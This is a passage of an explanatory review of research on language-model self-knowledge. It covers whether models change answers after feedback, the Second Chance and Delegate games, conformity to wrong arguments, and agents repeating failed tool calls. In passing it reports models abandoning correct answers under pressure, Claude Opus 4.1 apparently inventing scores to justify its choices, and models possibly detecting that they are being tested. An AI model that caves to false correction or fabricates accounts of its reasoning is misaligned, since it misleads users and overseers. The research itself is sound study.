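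Before challenging the models on a set of moral questions, Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict 21 times. The challenges had a larger effect where the model's verdicts had been divided than where all 21 had agreed. The difference was 39.7 points for a stated opposing opinion and 36.5 points for a mild objection. These effects are measured against the control, so drift cannot explain them. Uncertainty seems to make models more responsive to the challenge itself, as it should in the Bayesian example.

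Even so, confidence only partly keeps models from changing their answers. In the models that opposing opinions moved most, questions with unanimous verdicts contributed about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that initial confidence hardly predicted which right answers a model would give up, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Models often abandoned answers they had given a probability above 0.99. In that study, too, the text contained a wrong answer, and one repeated wrong answer moved models more than a named speaker did.

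A wrong answer can be even more persuasive when it comes with an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model. They did so more often, by 7.1 points on average, when the argument was attributed to the models themselves, as one would expect if they give extra weight to views they take to be their own.

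These studies suggest that models differ greatly in how readily they accept correction, and that most accept it too readily. Comparing models by their scores in the Second Chance Game is therefore risky, because a model that predicts itself well but resists correction could score lower than one that is average at predicting itself but very compliant.

### Separating belief from self-prediction

Using only questions that the model missed makes all the feedback honest, but the model may still disbelieve it. A model that was 95% sure that the answer was the Don has just as much reason to doubt true feedback as false feedback, because the message and its confidence are the same in both cases. The restriction also removes about half of the multiple-choice questions and leaves a harder set, on which models tend to be less confident.

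A more informative test would include both questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and compare them at equal baseline confidence. If a model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones when its confidence in both was 70%, something other than that confidence must be influencing it, most likely a fresh attempt at the question. If the two rates are the same, the model is reacting to the message and its own confidence, regardless of whether its answer was right.

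An even simpler test would leave out the claim that the model was wrong. Ackerman's messages cover three of the four combinations of a claim and an order.

| | Told to give a different answer | Told only to choose again |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the answer was wrong | Strong prompt | Milder prompt |
| Not told that the answer was wrong | Not tested | Neutral control |

The untested message might read, "Your earlier answer is not shown here. Choose a different answer from the one you gave." A model can follow this instruction even if it believes its old answer was right. If it changes its answer much more often than under the strong prompt, disbelief in the feedback was holding the scores down. If the rate stays about the same, the model more likely has trouble finding or suppressing its old answer. The model also can't rely on avoiding the usual mistake, because nothing in the message indicates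 that it made one.

Experimenters could also state how reliable the feedback is, as Kumaran and colleagues did for their adviser. The prompt might say that the verdict comes from a marking program that is right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time. If the model repeats confident answers because it doubts the feedback, it should start to change them as the stated reliability rises, while changing unsure answers at all three levels. If the model can't work out its old answer, the stated reliability should make little difference, although it might also make the model choose more erratically. Some overreaction is likely at the low end, given how Gemma treated an adviser that was no better than chance.

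A harder problem is that a model may suspect it is in an experiment, because a conversation with a gap where its answer should be doesn't look like ordinary use. This suspicion could bias the results in either direction, since the model might discount the feedback as part of the set-up, or infer that the tester wants a different answer and give one. Huang and Zhang refer to a method by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa that replays material from live use to make models less aware of being tested. A second-chance task could easily borrow the idea. If a user opens a new conversation with "I asked you this yesterday, and your answer turned out to be wrong", the earlier answer is missing for an ordinary reason and the prompt needs no gap.

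### Whether to deceive the model

Ackerman's false verdicts and the invented adviser are both forms of deception. So is the neutral control, since no response was lost in transmission.

The main argument for deceiving the model is that it gives experimenters more control. If every question gets the same message, the wording can't explain differences in the results. Experimenters can assign invented advice freely, so that a strong adviser disagrees with right and wrong answers equally often, whereas a real one would disagree more often with wrong answers. Users also often tell models false things, sometimes with great confidence, so it matters whether a model sticks to a right answer when they do. And the usual harms to human participants, such as leaving with a false belief or a lower opinion of themselves, hardly apply to a model that keeps nothing from the conversation.

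One objection to false feedback is moral. As Ackerman notes, AI developers have begun to study "model welfare", the possibility that models have interests that deserve consideration. If they do, lying to them needs a justification. Even then, a false statement about a quiz answer seems a minor wrong compared with much else that researchers do to models, so this objection is probably not decisive at present.

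The practical objection is stronger. Experimental economists mostly refuse to deceive participants, because people who expect lies stop responding to the conditions the experimenter describes. A single model doesn't remember being deceived, but later models can be trained on papers and transcripts from such experiments. They could learn that "Your answer was incorrect" is often untrue when the answer is missing from the conversation. Their disbelief would then be reasonable, and scores from different generations of models would no longer be comparable. Outside experiments, a model that has learned to distrust corrections is also less useful to people who correct it sincerely.

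Testing self-prediction doesn't require deceiving the model. An instruction to give a different answer is honest if it doesn't claim the earlier one was wrong, and so is a control that reads "Your earlier answer is not shown here. Choose again."

An experimenter can study how models respond to false feedback without misleading them about how reliable it is. A program can reverse the true verdict on a random 10% of questions, and the experimenter can tell the model that the verdicts are 90% reliable. But the experiment has to be much larger. With Ackerman's 947 multiple-choice questions and an average model, only about 45 right answers would be called wrong, compared with about 455 when every answer is called wrong.

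## Revising when the earlier answer is in view

In ordinary use, a wrong answer stays in the conversation. For example, a user might ask which river flows into the Caspian Sea and get the answer "the Don". When the user replies "That's wrong", the software sends the whole exchange back to the model, including the answer it needs to avoid.

Showing the model its earlier answer removes the main difficulty of the Second Chance Game, which hides that answer. The model no longer has to predict that it would have said the Don. Any other model could read the same transcript and rule out the Don just as easily, so success requires no privileged access.

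A visible answer also creates two new difficulties. Language models tend to repeat what they have just read, and they may favor an answer because they gave it earlier, as in the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found. Studies with visible answers are therefore better measures of how well models use feedback than of what they know about themselves. They still help to interpret the Second Chance Game, because if a model repeats a rejected answer that it can read, then a model that repeats a hidden one may still have worked out what it had said.

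### What the word "wrong" is worth

Several early studies reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. In many cases, the improvement depended on an answer key, which the experimenters used to let the model revise only its wrong answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated this procedure with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then took away the key, so the models had to decide whether to keep each answer. In each round, the model reviewed its answer, wrote down any problems and answered again. The tests included CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

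| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, with answer key | Two rounds, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

An answer key raises scores in two ways that require no insight from the model. It protects right answers, because the procedure stops as soon as the model gives one. On multiple-choice questions, it also shortens the list of options. Huang and colleagues showed how much this is worth by calculating the score of a program that guesses among the options it has not yet tried. If x is its accuracy so far, one more round gives

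new accuracy = x + (1 − x) / (number of options left)

The program starts from GPT-3.5's 75.8% and has four options left on each missed question, so it corrects a quarter of them and reaches 81.9%. In the next round it corrects a third of the rest and reaches 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, less than two points more. Starting from GPT-4's 82.0%, the program reaches 91.0% after two rounds, well above GPT-4's 85.5%. After four rounds it always scores 100%.

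The same arithmetic applies to questions with four options. The average model in Ackerman's study got 48% of the multiple-choice questions right. If it could see its wrong answers, knew they were wrong and guessed among the other three options, it would score 65% without learning anything about the questions. Higher accuracy after a model is told it was wrong is therefore poor evidence that it has understood its mistake.

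When models revised without the answer key, every score in the table fell. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Asking a model to find problems may push it to invent some, but Huang and colleagues still saw GPT-4-Turbo drop from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K after two rounds when the prompt said that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. These models are from 2023, and many current ones check their work before they give a first answer, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, though ruling out a wrong option still improves the odds of guessing correctly among the rest.

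### People and models on the same task

People can improve their answers by taking a second look, even when nobody tells them which ones are wrong. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared people with models under the same rules. Each participant answers a question, then sees the question again with an earlier answer and keeps or changes that answer. The earlier answer can be the participant's own or come from another participant, whether a person or a model.

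One task gives a mathematics question and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and asks which of four lines of reasoning leads to that answer. The table shows accuracy when people and models revised their own answers. The last column comes from a further experiment where the researchers told the models which of their answers were wrong.

| | First pass | Second pass, no feedback | Wrong answers corrected after "incorrect" |
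|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 17.1% |
| People, on average | 83.0% | 88.0% | Not tested |

People gained five points, while the models hardly changed. On another task, guessing the star rating that went with a film review, people's errors shrank in the second pass but all five models' errors grew. On the mathematics task, the models could partly distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones, revising the wrong ones at least three times as often, but the replacements were not good enough to raise their scores.

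Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no new information about the question. This cannot fully explain why people and models differed, since the people received no new information either. A second look may help people because they make careless slips the first time. The comparison included only 10 to 15 crowdworkers per task. The models were also prompted to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. With a more neutral prompt, they revised film ratings much less often and did less damage.

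The last column shows a second-chance task in which the model could see its earlier answer. The message began "Your previous answer is incorrect" and asked the model to reconsider. A model that ruled out its old answer and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3% of its mistakes. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude clearly did better than that. Llama and Mistral scored very close to 16.7%, which is what a model would score if it repeated half of its wrong answers and guessed on the rest. But the score doesn't distinguish repeated answers from new wrong ones.

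In the Second Chance Game, every model Ackerman examined that had a significant lift scored above 25% on missed questions, the guessing level when the old answer can be picked again. The questions and most of the models differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. But Llama and Mistral did worse than guessing even with their old answers in view, so a low score on a hidden-answer task could also come from trouble using the feedback.

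### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Telling a model only that its answer is incorrect gives it little information for revising it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models improve when the feedback is nearly ideal. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, another model, the feedback generator, receives the right answer, a worked solution if there is one, and all the solver's earlier attempts. It explains what went wrong without revealing the answer, and software masks the answer if it appears anyway. The solver then tries again with the whole history in view, up to ten times.

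The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. On most of the nine question sets, accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which is the accuracy of a solver that fully uses its feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

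Llama 4 Maverick finished at about 47% on AIME and 86% on GPQA when the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" Feedback with detailed explanations raised these scores to 73.3% and 96.5%.

The 86% is worse than it looks, because GPQA questions have only four options and the solver had ten attempts, with every option it had already tried in view. By crossing those out, it would have found the right answer by its fourth attempt at the latest. On two other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models often returned to the same one or two options round after round, even though they could see their earlier answers.

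The researchers tested four possible causes of the plateau and found little support for any of them.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Compare the solver's average token probability in the first round with its later accuracy | No significant correlation |
| Familiar subjects | Compare questions about things with many and few Wikipedia page views | No consistent pattern |
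| Long chains of reasoning | Compare problems that need more or fewer steps | Minimal correlation |
| Questions that defeat every model | Compare the unsolved questions of different models | Little overlap |

A model can change an answer without correcting it, which may explain why the result on confidence seems to conflict with the evidence that models change their unsure answers most readily. In long multiplication, the main task in this test, an unsure model may replace one wrong product with another. An average over every token in a calculation is also a rough measure of how sure the model is of the result.

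Repetition explains part of the plateau. Jiang and colleagues had two of the Llama models write 25 answers per round at a raised temperature, discarded those already tried and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better than raising the temperature alone, but scores still fell short of the target. The remaining problems were presumably too hard for the solver even with a good explanation. OpenAI's o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of Claude's unsolved cases, depending on the test and the mode, to "feedback resistance" rather than poor feedback. That category covers any failure to use clear feedback, including failures caused by a lack of skill rather than stubbornness.

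A model may also simply not know the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly twice in a row. Asking again, up to the tenth turn, corrected only three. Asking in a new chat corrected none, so the visible earlier answer was not what prevented the model from answering correctly. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

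Newer models still plateau. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models failed to solve many hard problems even after several turns of a teacher's feedback. Models do make some use of feedback, though. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that feedback raised the share of flawed replies a large model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share a small model fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%.

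### Copying an answer and defending it

Visible mistakes affect strong models even when nobody points them out. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. The scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. Smaller models did worse the more often the same mistake appeared. On multiple-choice tests, Nam and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random, so many were ones the small models would not have given themselves. Seeing an answer therefore seems to influence a model even when it would not have chosen that answer. But the models had no reason to think the answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correction would overcome this influence.

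In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, answered four-option questions with a few sentences of reasoning. It then read a note saying that another participant had chosen a different option, which was in fact the right one. The model corrected 80% of its wrong answers when its earlier reply was missing from the text, but only 23% when its reasoning and answer were visible.

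This may have little to do with a model defending its own view. Visible reasoning also protected right answers against wrong notes, whether Ni presented the reasoning as the model's own or as another participant's. By contrast, the Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues tested largely stopped favouring its earlier answer once the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. But Gemma's prompt contained only an answer, while Qwen's contained an argument for one. An argument may influence a model regardless of who wrote it, whereas a bare answer may carry extra weight only if it is presented as the model's own.

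### Repeating a failed tool call

Copying can make a model more likely to repeat an attempt even when the attempt is clearly marked as a failure. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied this in agents, models that act by writing commands, or calls, to software tools. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and an error message to the transcript and prompts the model to continue. Gumaan's main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding a contact or creating a calendar event.

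The six models were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the weaker models in the comparison with people, has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest of the six. The results may not carry over to the models most people use.

Gumaan measures the effect of a failure record by its corrective gain, which is the fall in the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the failed call again:

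corrective gain = ln P(before the attempt) − ln P(after the failure record)

A positive gain means that the record made a repeat less likely, as it should. A negative gain means that it backfired. To find out why, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." This splits the effect into a copying part, which comes from the presence of the call in the text, and a meaning part, which comes from the news that it failed:

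copying part = ln P(after the neutral record) − ln P(before the attempt)

meaning part = ln P(after the failure record) − ln P(after the neutral record)

corrective gain = −(copying part + meaning part)

In an invented example, a model has a 0.02 probability of writing a particular faulty call. The probability rises to 0.16 when the transcript contains the call and the neutral message, and to 0.20 when the error message replaces the neutral one. The copying part is ln(0.16/0.02), or 2.08, and the meaning part is ln(0.20/0.16), or 0.22. The corrective gain is the negative of their sum, −2.30, and copying accounts for 90% of the increase in log probability.

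The real gain was negative for all six models. Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. On average, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. Its surface form (the exact string of characters) accounted for 83% of the harm. The part due to meaning was also slightly harmful, perhaps because an error message has to mention the tool again. In another test, where the models repaired Python programs, the error messages slightly discouraged repeats, but the effect of copying was many times larger.

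Individual models differed widely from the average. When Gumaan always took the most probable token, no model wrote the failed call before the attempt. After the attempt, the two smallest models repeated the call exactly in more than 40% of cases, and two others never did.

A more detailed error message had no measurable effect, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call again in the error message made a repeat more likely. Replacing the call with a description of the failure, such as a badly formatted argument, removed 76% of the harm. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from removing the text the model could copy. The description may still help the model write a better call.

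Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks on its own, always taking the most probable token.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript shows the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| A description replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
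| The software deletes the attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The transcript shows the call, but software blocks repeats | 8% | 42% |

With so few tasks, the reduction in repeats from the description could be due to chance. The block clearly reduced repeats but didn't help the model solve more tasks. Deleting the attempt led to by far the most repeats. It restores the text that led to the mistake, so a model that always picks the most probable token will usually make the same mistake again.

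Starting over can work if something makes the next attempt different. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models wrote better programs when they sampled a new one than when they tried to repair a failed one. When they could see the failed program, they mostly made local edits. A second-chance task can also leave the earlier answer out of the prompt, but the prompt still differs from the original because it includes a message that the answer was wrong.

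### Failed moves in games

Gumaan had made the faulty calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name. The model would probably not have written most of them. In the later study of Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, Gumaan also included moves the models were likely to choose, and the results were quite different. The table shows how often a failed move was the model's top choice, pooled over eight models in the same size range.

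| Probability of the move before the attempt | Before | After a record that shows the move | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |

Likely mistakes became less probable once the transcript recorded the failure, as they should, but the models still repeated 38% of them. Moves the models would never have chosen became more probable. Writing a move into the transcript seems to pull its probability towards a middling level, however probable it was before. If one failed move was originally 2.7 times as probable as another, it was on average only about 1.2 times as probable after both had appeared in the transcript. When the transcript contained a description without the move itself, the ratio was still about 2.1.

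When a model chooses its own moves, its mistakes are mostly moves it was already likely to make. A record of the failure helps the model avoid repeating those mistakes, but not enough. The harm in the tool-call study may therefore come largely from planting mistakes that the models would not have made, although Gumaan has not tested this for tool calls. Even with planted moves, the record clearly made only four of the eight models more likely to repeat them, and it made one model, Llama-3.2-1B, less likely to do so. The harm was clear only for illegal moves, not for legal moves that lost the game.

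For likely mistakes, the description reduced repeats only to 60%, compared with 38% after a record that shows the move. As in a second-chance task with a hidden answer, the description doesn't identify the move to avoid. The fall to 60% may not come entirely from self-prediction, because a description that mentions a full column lets a model find the illegal move by checking the board.

Seeing the old move made it easier for these models to abandon it. By contrast, the Gemma model in the study by Kumaran and colleagues changed visible answers less often than hidden ones. The feedback may explain the difference, since the models in the game learned from the referee that a move had failed, whereas Gemma received only another model's opinion.

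Size and training both seem to affect copying. The tool-call study included one model family, SmolLM2, in three sizes, and the larger models copied less. Gumaan also tested successive versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on the games. The version without post-training already tended to repeat planted moves, and most of that tendency disappeared after DPO, which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies. Large commercial models go through much more post-training, so they may copy failed actions far less, but Gumaan's experiments cannot show whether they do.

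## Judging whether one knows: the Delegate Game and its contrast with second chances

A second-chance task tests whether a model can work out what it would answer. Researchers had earlier studied a different ability, which is telling whether an answer is likely to be right. That ability matters more in everyday use, because a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can look something up or ask for help.

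### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion weights. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see the lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Comparing listed options is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is right.

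Kadavath and colleagues also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The largest models did this quite well, and did better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question. But they point out that such a judgement is about the world. The claim "The Don flows into the Caspian Sea", for example, is false no matter who proposed it.

To study self-knowledge more directly, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Each model first answered every trivia question in the training set 30 times at temperature 1. If 20 of those answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

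The table shows how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it usually got right from questions it usually got wrong. Each figure is the chance that a question from the first group received a higher prediction than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
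| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks, where the model's predictions were mostly too low. The predictions changed appropriately when text was added to the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised this to 78%.

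A model could do well on this test just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of the same size and design that had been trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave higher predictions for the questions it had got right than for those the other had, with averages of 0.46 against 0.41 for one model and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other. The predictions therefore contained some information specific to each model, but a gap of only about 0.06 suggests that they mostly reflected general difficulty.

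### Answering or delegating

In the Delegate Game, a model has to act on its confidence. It first sees 50 questions from the same collection as the game's questions. Each comes with the model's own baseline answer, not marked right or wrong, and a note on whether a simulated teammate got the question right. For each new question, the model then chooses whether to answer or pass it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score.

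Suppose the teammate got 20 of the 50 questions right. A well-calibrated model should then delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 40%. On the question about the Caspian Sea, it should answer if it gives the Don a probability of 50%, and delegate if it gives each of the four rivers 25%.

Ackerman added the teammate because a model choosing on its own might decide just by how hard a question looks. The teammate's results give the model a second indication of difficulty, which may differ from the one it learned in training. The design helped somewhat. In most comparisons, delegation tracked baseline entropy more closely than the models' stated confidence did, and tracked surface signs of difficulty less closely. In a simpler game without a teammate, models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass. General difficulty affected their decisions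 more in this game than in the Delegate Game.

Surface signs still have to be taken into account when interpreting the results. If a model delegates long questions and also tends to get long questions wrong, its delegations will match its errors even if it knows nothing about its own state. A partial correlation corrects for this. In effect, it compares questions that look equally hard and measures whether the model delegates the ones it would have missed. With a single surface sign, such as length, the formula is

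partial correlation = (r_DE − r_DL × r_EL) / √((1 − r_DL²)(1 − r_EL²))

where r_DE is the ordinary correlation between delegating and error, r_DL the one between delegating and length, and r_EL the one between error and length. If these are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.25. Length accounts for the rest of the original 0.4.

Ackerman controlled for several surface features of the questions at once. These included the subject and a human difficulty rating for the science questions, and the topic and the kind of answer required for the factual questions. Both analyses also controlled for question length and the share of characters that are not letters. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

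### How well the models delegated

Even after accounting for surface signs, many of the 17 models were more likely to delegate questions they had missed, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation between whether a model delegated and its baseline correctness was about 0.3, and few models had a significant result on all four question sets. Newer models did better. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions or between the two answer formats.

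Correctness is a harsh test of self-knowledge, because a model may be sure of a wrong answer or guess a right one. So Ackerman also compared delegation with baseline entropy, which reflects only how unsure the model was. On this measure the best model reached nearly 0.5, and most of the models that return probabilities had significant results on both multiple-choice sets. Models in thinking mode seemed to do worse, but their entropy was so low on almost every question that there was little variation to compare.

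A partial correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the remaining variation in decisions unexplained. Surface signs often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Some of these signs misled the models, since nearly 30% of those that made a model more likely to delegate were associated with *better* baseline performance. For instance, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

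Some models also hardly delegated at all. Nearly all of them delegated more to a stronger teammate, so they took its ability into account, but a few were reluctant to delegate even to one that had got every question right. OpenAI's models were the most consistently reluctant. Four of them were tested on two question sets in two formats each, and they were significantly biased towards answering in 15 of the 16 cases. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which may explain its mediocre results.

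Such a habit limits the correlation a model can achieve, however well it knows itself. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and delegates only ten, all of which it would have missed. Every delegation is a good one, but the ordinary correlation between delegating and error is only

(50 × 10 − 40 × 0) / √(50 × 50 × 90 × 10) = 0.33

because the model also answered 40 questions it should have passed on. A reluctant model with a perfect sense of when to delegate could therefore score little more than the best model did.

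Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly for less obvious reasons. When the prompt let it explain its choices, its explanations contradicted one another. The prompt didn't state how many of the first 50 questions the model had got right, but in one case it wrote that it had got 11 right and should delegate, and in another that it had got 32 right and should answer. It seems to have invented scores to suit its decisions.

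Good delegation should raise the team's score. Suppose a model and its teammate are each right half the time. If the model knew exactly which of its answers were right, it could keep those and delegate the rest, bringing the team to 75%. Delegating at random would leave the team at 50%. Ackerman found that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than its stronger member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams did substantially worse than their stronger member.

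### Delegating without judging

A model could also delegate when it is uncertain without monitoring its own uncertainty. In the ordinary game, its next token can be A, B, C, D or the letter for delegating. Suppose the letter for delegating always has a weight of 0.3, on the same scale as the probabilities of the rivers. A model that gives the Don 0.97 will answer C, but one that gives each river 0.25 will delegate without judging its chances of being right, because 0.3 is the largest weight.

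To rule this out, Ackerman ran a decision-only version. The model sees the question and outputs only whether it will answer or delegate. If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again and answers it. The answer letters no longer compete with the decision, so the model's uncertainty has to affect its choice in some other way. The models selected for this test still mostly delegated the questions they had been unsure about, but the effect was smaller. Competition between letters may therefore explain part of the original result, though Ackerman notes that the awkward procedure could also have confused the models.

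A developer could also have trained a model to know which kinds of question it is bad at. The model would then have knowledge about itself that it did not get by monitoring anything. Ackerman considers this an unlikely explanation for all the results, because models from several developers succeeded, and they did as well on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have trained them to expect.

### The two games side by side

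The Delegate Game requires only a rough sense of how likely the model is to be right, while the Second Chance Game requires the answer itself.

| | Delegate Game | Second Chance Game |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must work out | Whether it would be right | Which answer it gave |
| What it does with this | Answers or delegates | Avoids that answer |
| Measure | Partial correlation with correctness or entropy | Normalised lift |
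| Best result | About 0.3 or nearly 0.5 | About half the possible lift |
| What the measure corrects for | Surface signs of difficulty | Changes that happen anyway |

Different models do well in each game. The next table combines the Delegate Game results from Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, with the Second Chance Game results from the published paper.

| Model | Delegating | Avoiding an earlier answer |
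|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Significant on all four question sets | Passed every strategy test on both multiple-choice sets |
| GPT-4.1 | Surprisingly weak compared with GPT-4o | Passed every strategy test on both multiple-choice sets |
| Grok 3 | Significant on all four question sets | Significant lift on both multiple-choice sets, but entropy rose |
| DeepSeek Chat | Significant on all four question sets | Significant lift on only one multiple-choice set, without favouring the second choice |

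Ackerman concludes that predicting one's own answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one. The contrast between GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 fits this, although GPT-4o does well at both. The conclusion is also plausible because a signal that tracks entropy cannot identify which answer letter the model would choose. But the scores alone are fairly weak evidence for two separate skills, because several other differences could produce the same pattern.

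GPT-4.1 may delegate badly because its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that its entropy differed relatively little between right and wrong answers. Such a model could detect its own uncertainty perfectly and still delegate the wrong questions.

Habits could affect scores just as much. A bias towards answering rather than delegating lowers a model's score in the Delegate Game. Following instructions literally raises its score in the Second Chance Game, because the prompt tells the model to give a different answer. OpenAI's models have the bias towards answering and may also follow instructions literally, so they could do relatively badly in the Delegate Game and well in the Second Chance Game even if they are no better at telling what they would answer than at judging whether they would be right. Grok 3 had the opposite bias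 and delegated too much.

Noise also affects the two scores differently. A model's answers can change when it is asked the same question again, so the baseline in the Delegate Game is an imperfect record of what the model knew when it decided whether to delegate. Leaving out the questions on which answers had changed reduced the advantage of newer models but did not remove it. The normalised lift, by contrast, already allows for these changes.

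Unlike the normalised lift, the partial correlation removes part of what a model could know about a question without knowing anything about itself. A model therefore gets full credit under the lift for avoiding the mistake that any similar model would make. So a model that relies on knowledge of how models generally behave could do well at second chances and poorly at delegating.

A fairer comparison would use the same prompt for both tasks. The model would see a question with its earlier answer missing, and would either give a different answer or say whether the missing one was probably right. Neither task would involve a teammate, and both could include a control about another model's answer. If some models still did well at only one task, delegation habits could not explain the difference.

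### Grok 3's volunteered answers

Grok 3 is the most interesting case because it volunteered answers while delegating, and many of them matched its baseline answers. When asked for the date of the Terraria update that added sawmills, it answered May 16, 2011 at baseline, with a probability of 0.74, and volunteered the same date while delegating. On another question, its baseline answer was "Francisco Tamburini", with a probability of only 0.29, and it volunteered "Carlos Thays" while delegating. On the short-answer science questions, the volunteered answers were worded differently from the baseline answers but often took the same general approach.

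Yet Grok 3 did not raise its change rate on either short-answer set in the Second Chance Game. This may be because Grok 3 had already decided to delegate when it wrote the date, whereas in a second-chance task it would have needed the date before writing anything.

Grok 3's reasons for delegating were not convincing either. In the Terraria example, it wrote that the teammate had got only five of the first 50 questions right and that it had little confidence in the teammate, but it delegated anyway to see whether the teammate might know. It also had a candidate answer with a fairly high probability, but it used neither that answer nor the teammate's record. This looks more like a habit of deferring than a failure to detect confidence.

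### Having a confidence signal and acting on it

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may represent how good its answer is without reliably acting on that information. But there is now stronger evidence that models can act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated them with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, and its first-round confidence predicted which ones about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant outside text.

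The researchers then took a pattern that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions and added it to Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. So the pattern affects the decision, but it may not represent only confidence. The researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the pattern probably also pushed the model directly towards or away from declining.

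Acting on confidence also did not help GPT-4o much. Declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well (0.90 on the scale used for Kadavath's predictors), so it should have gained far more by keeping only the answers it was most confident in. Confidence was the best predictor of which questions it declined, but it predicted them only loosely.

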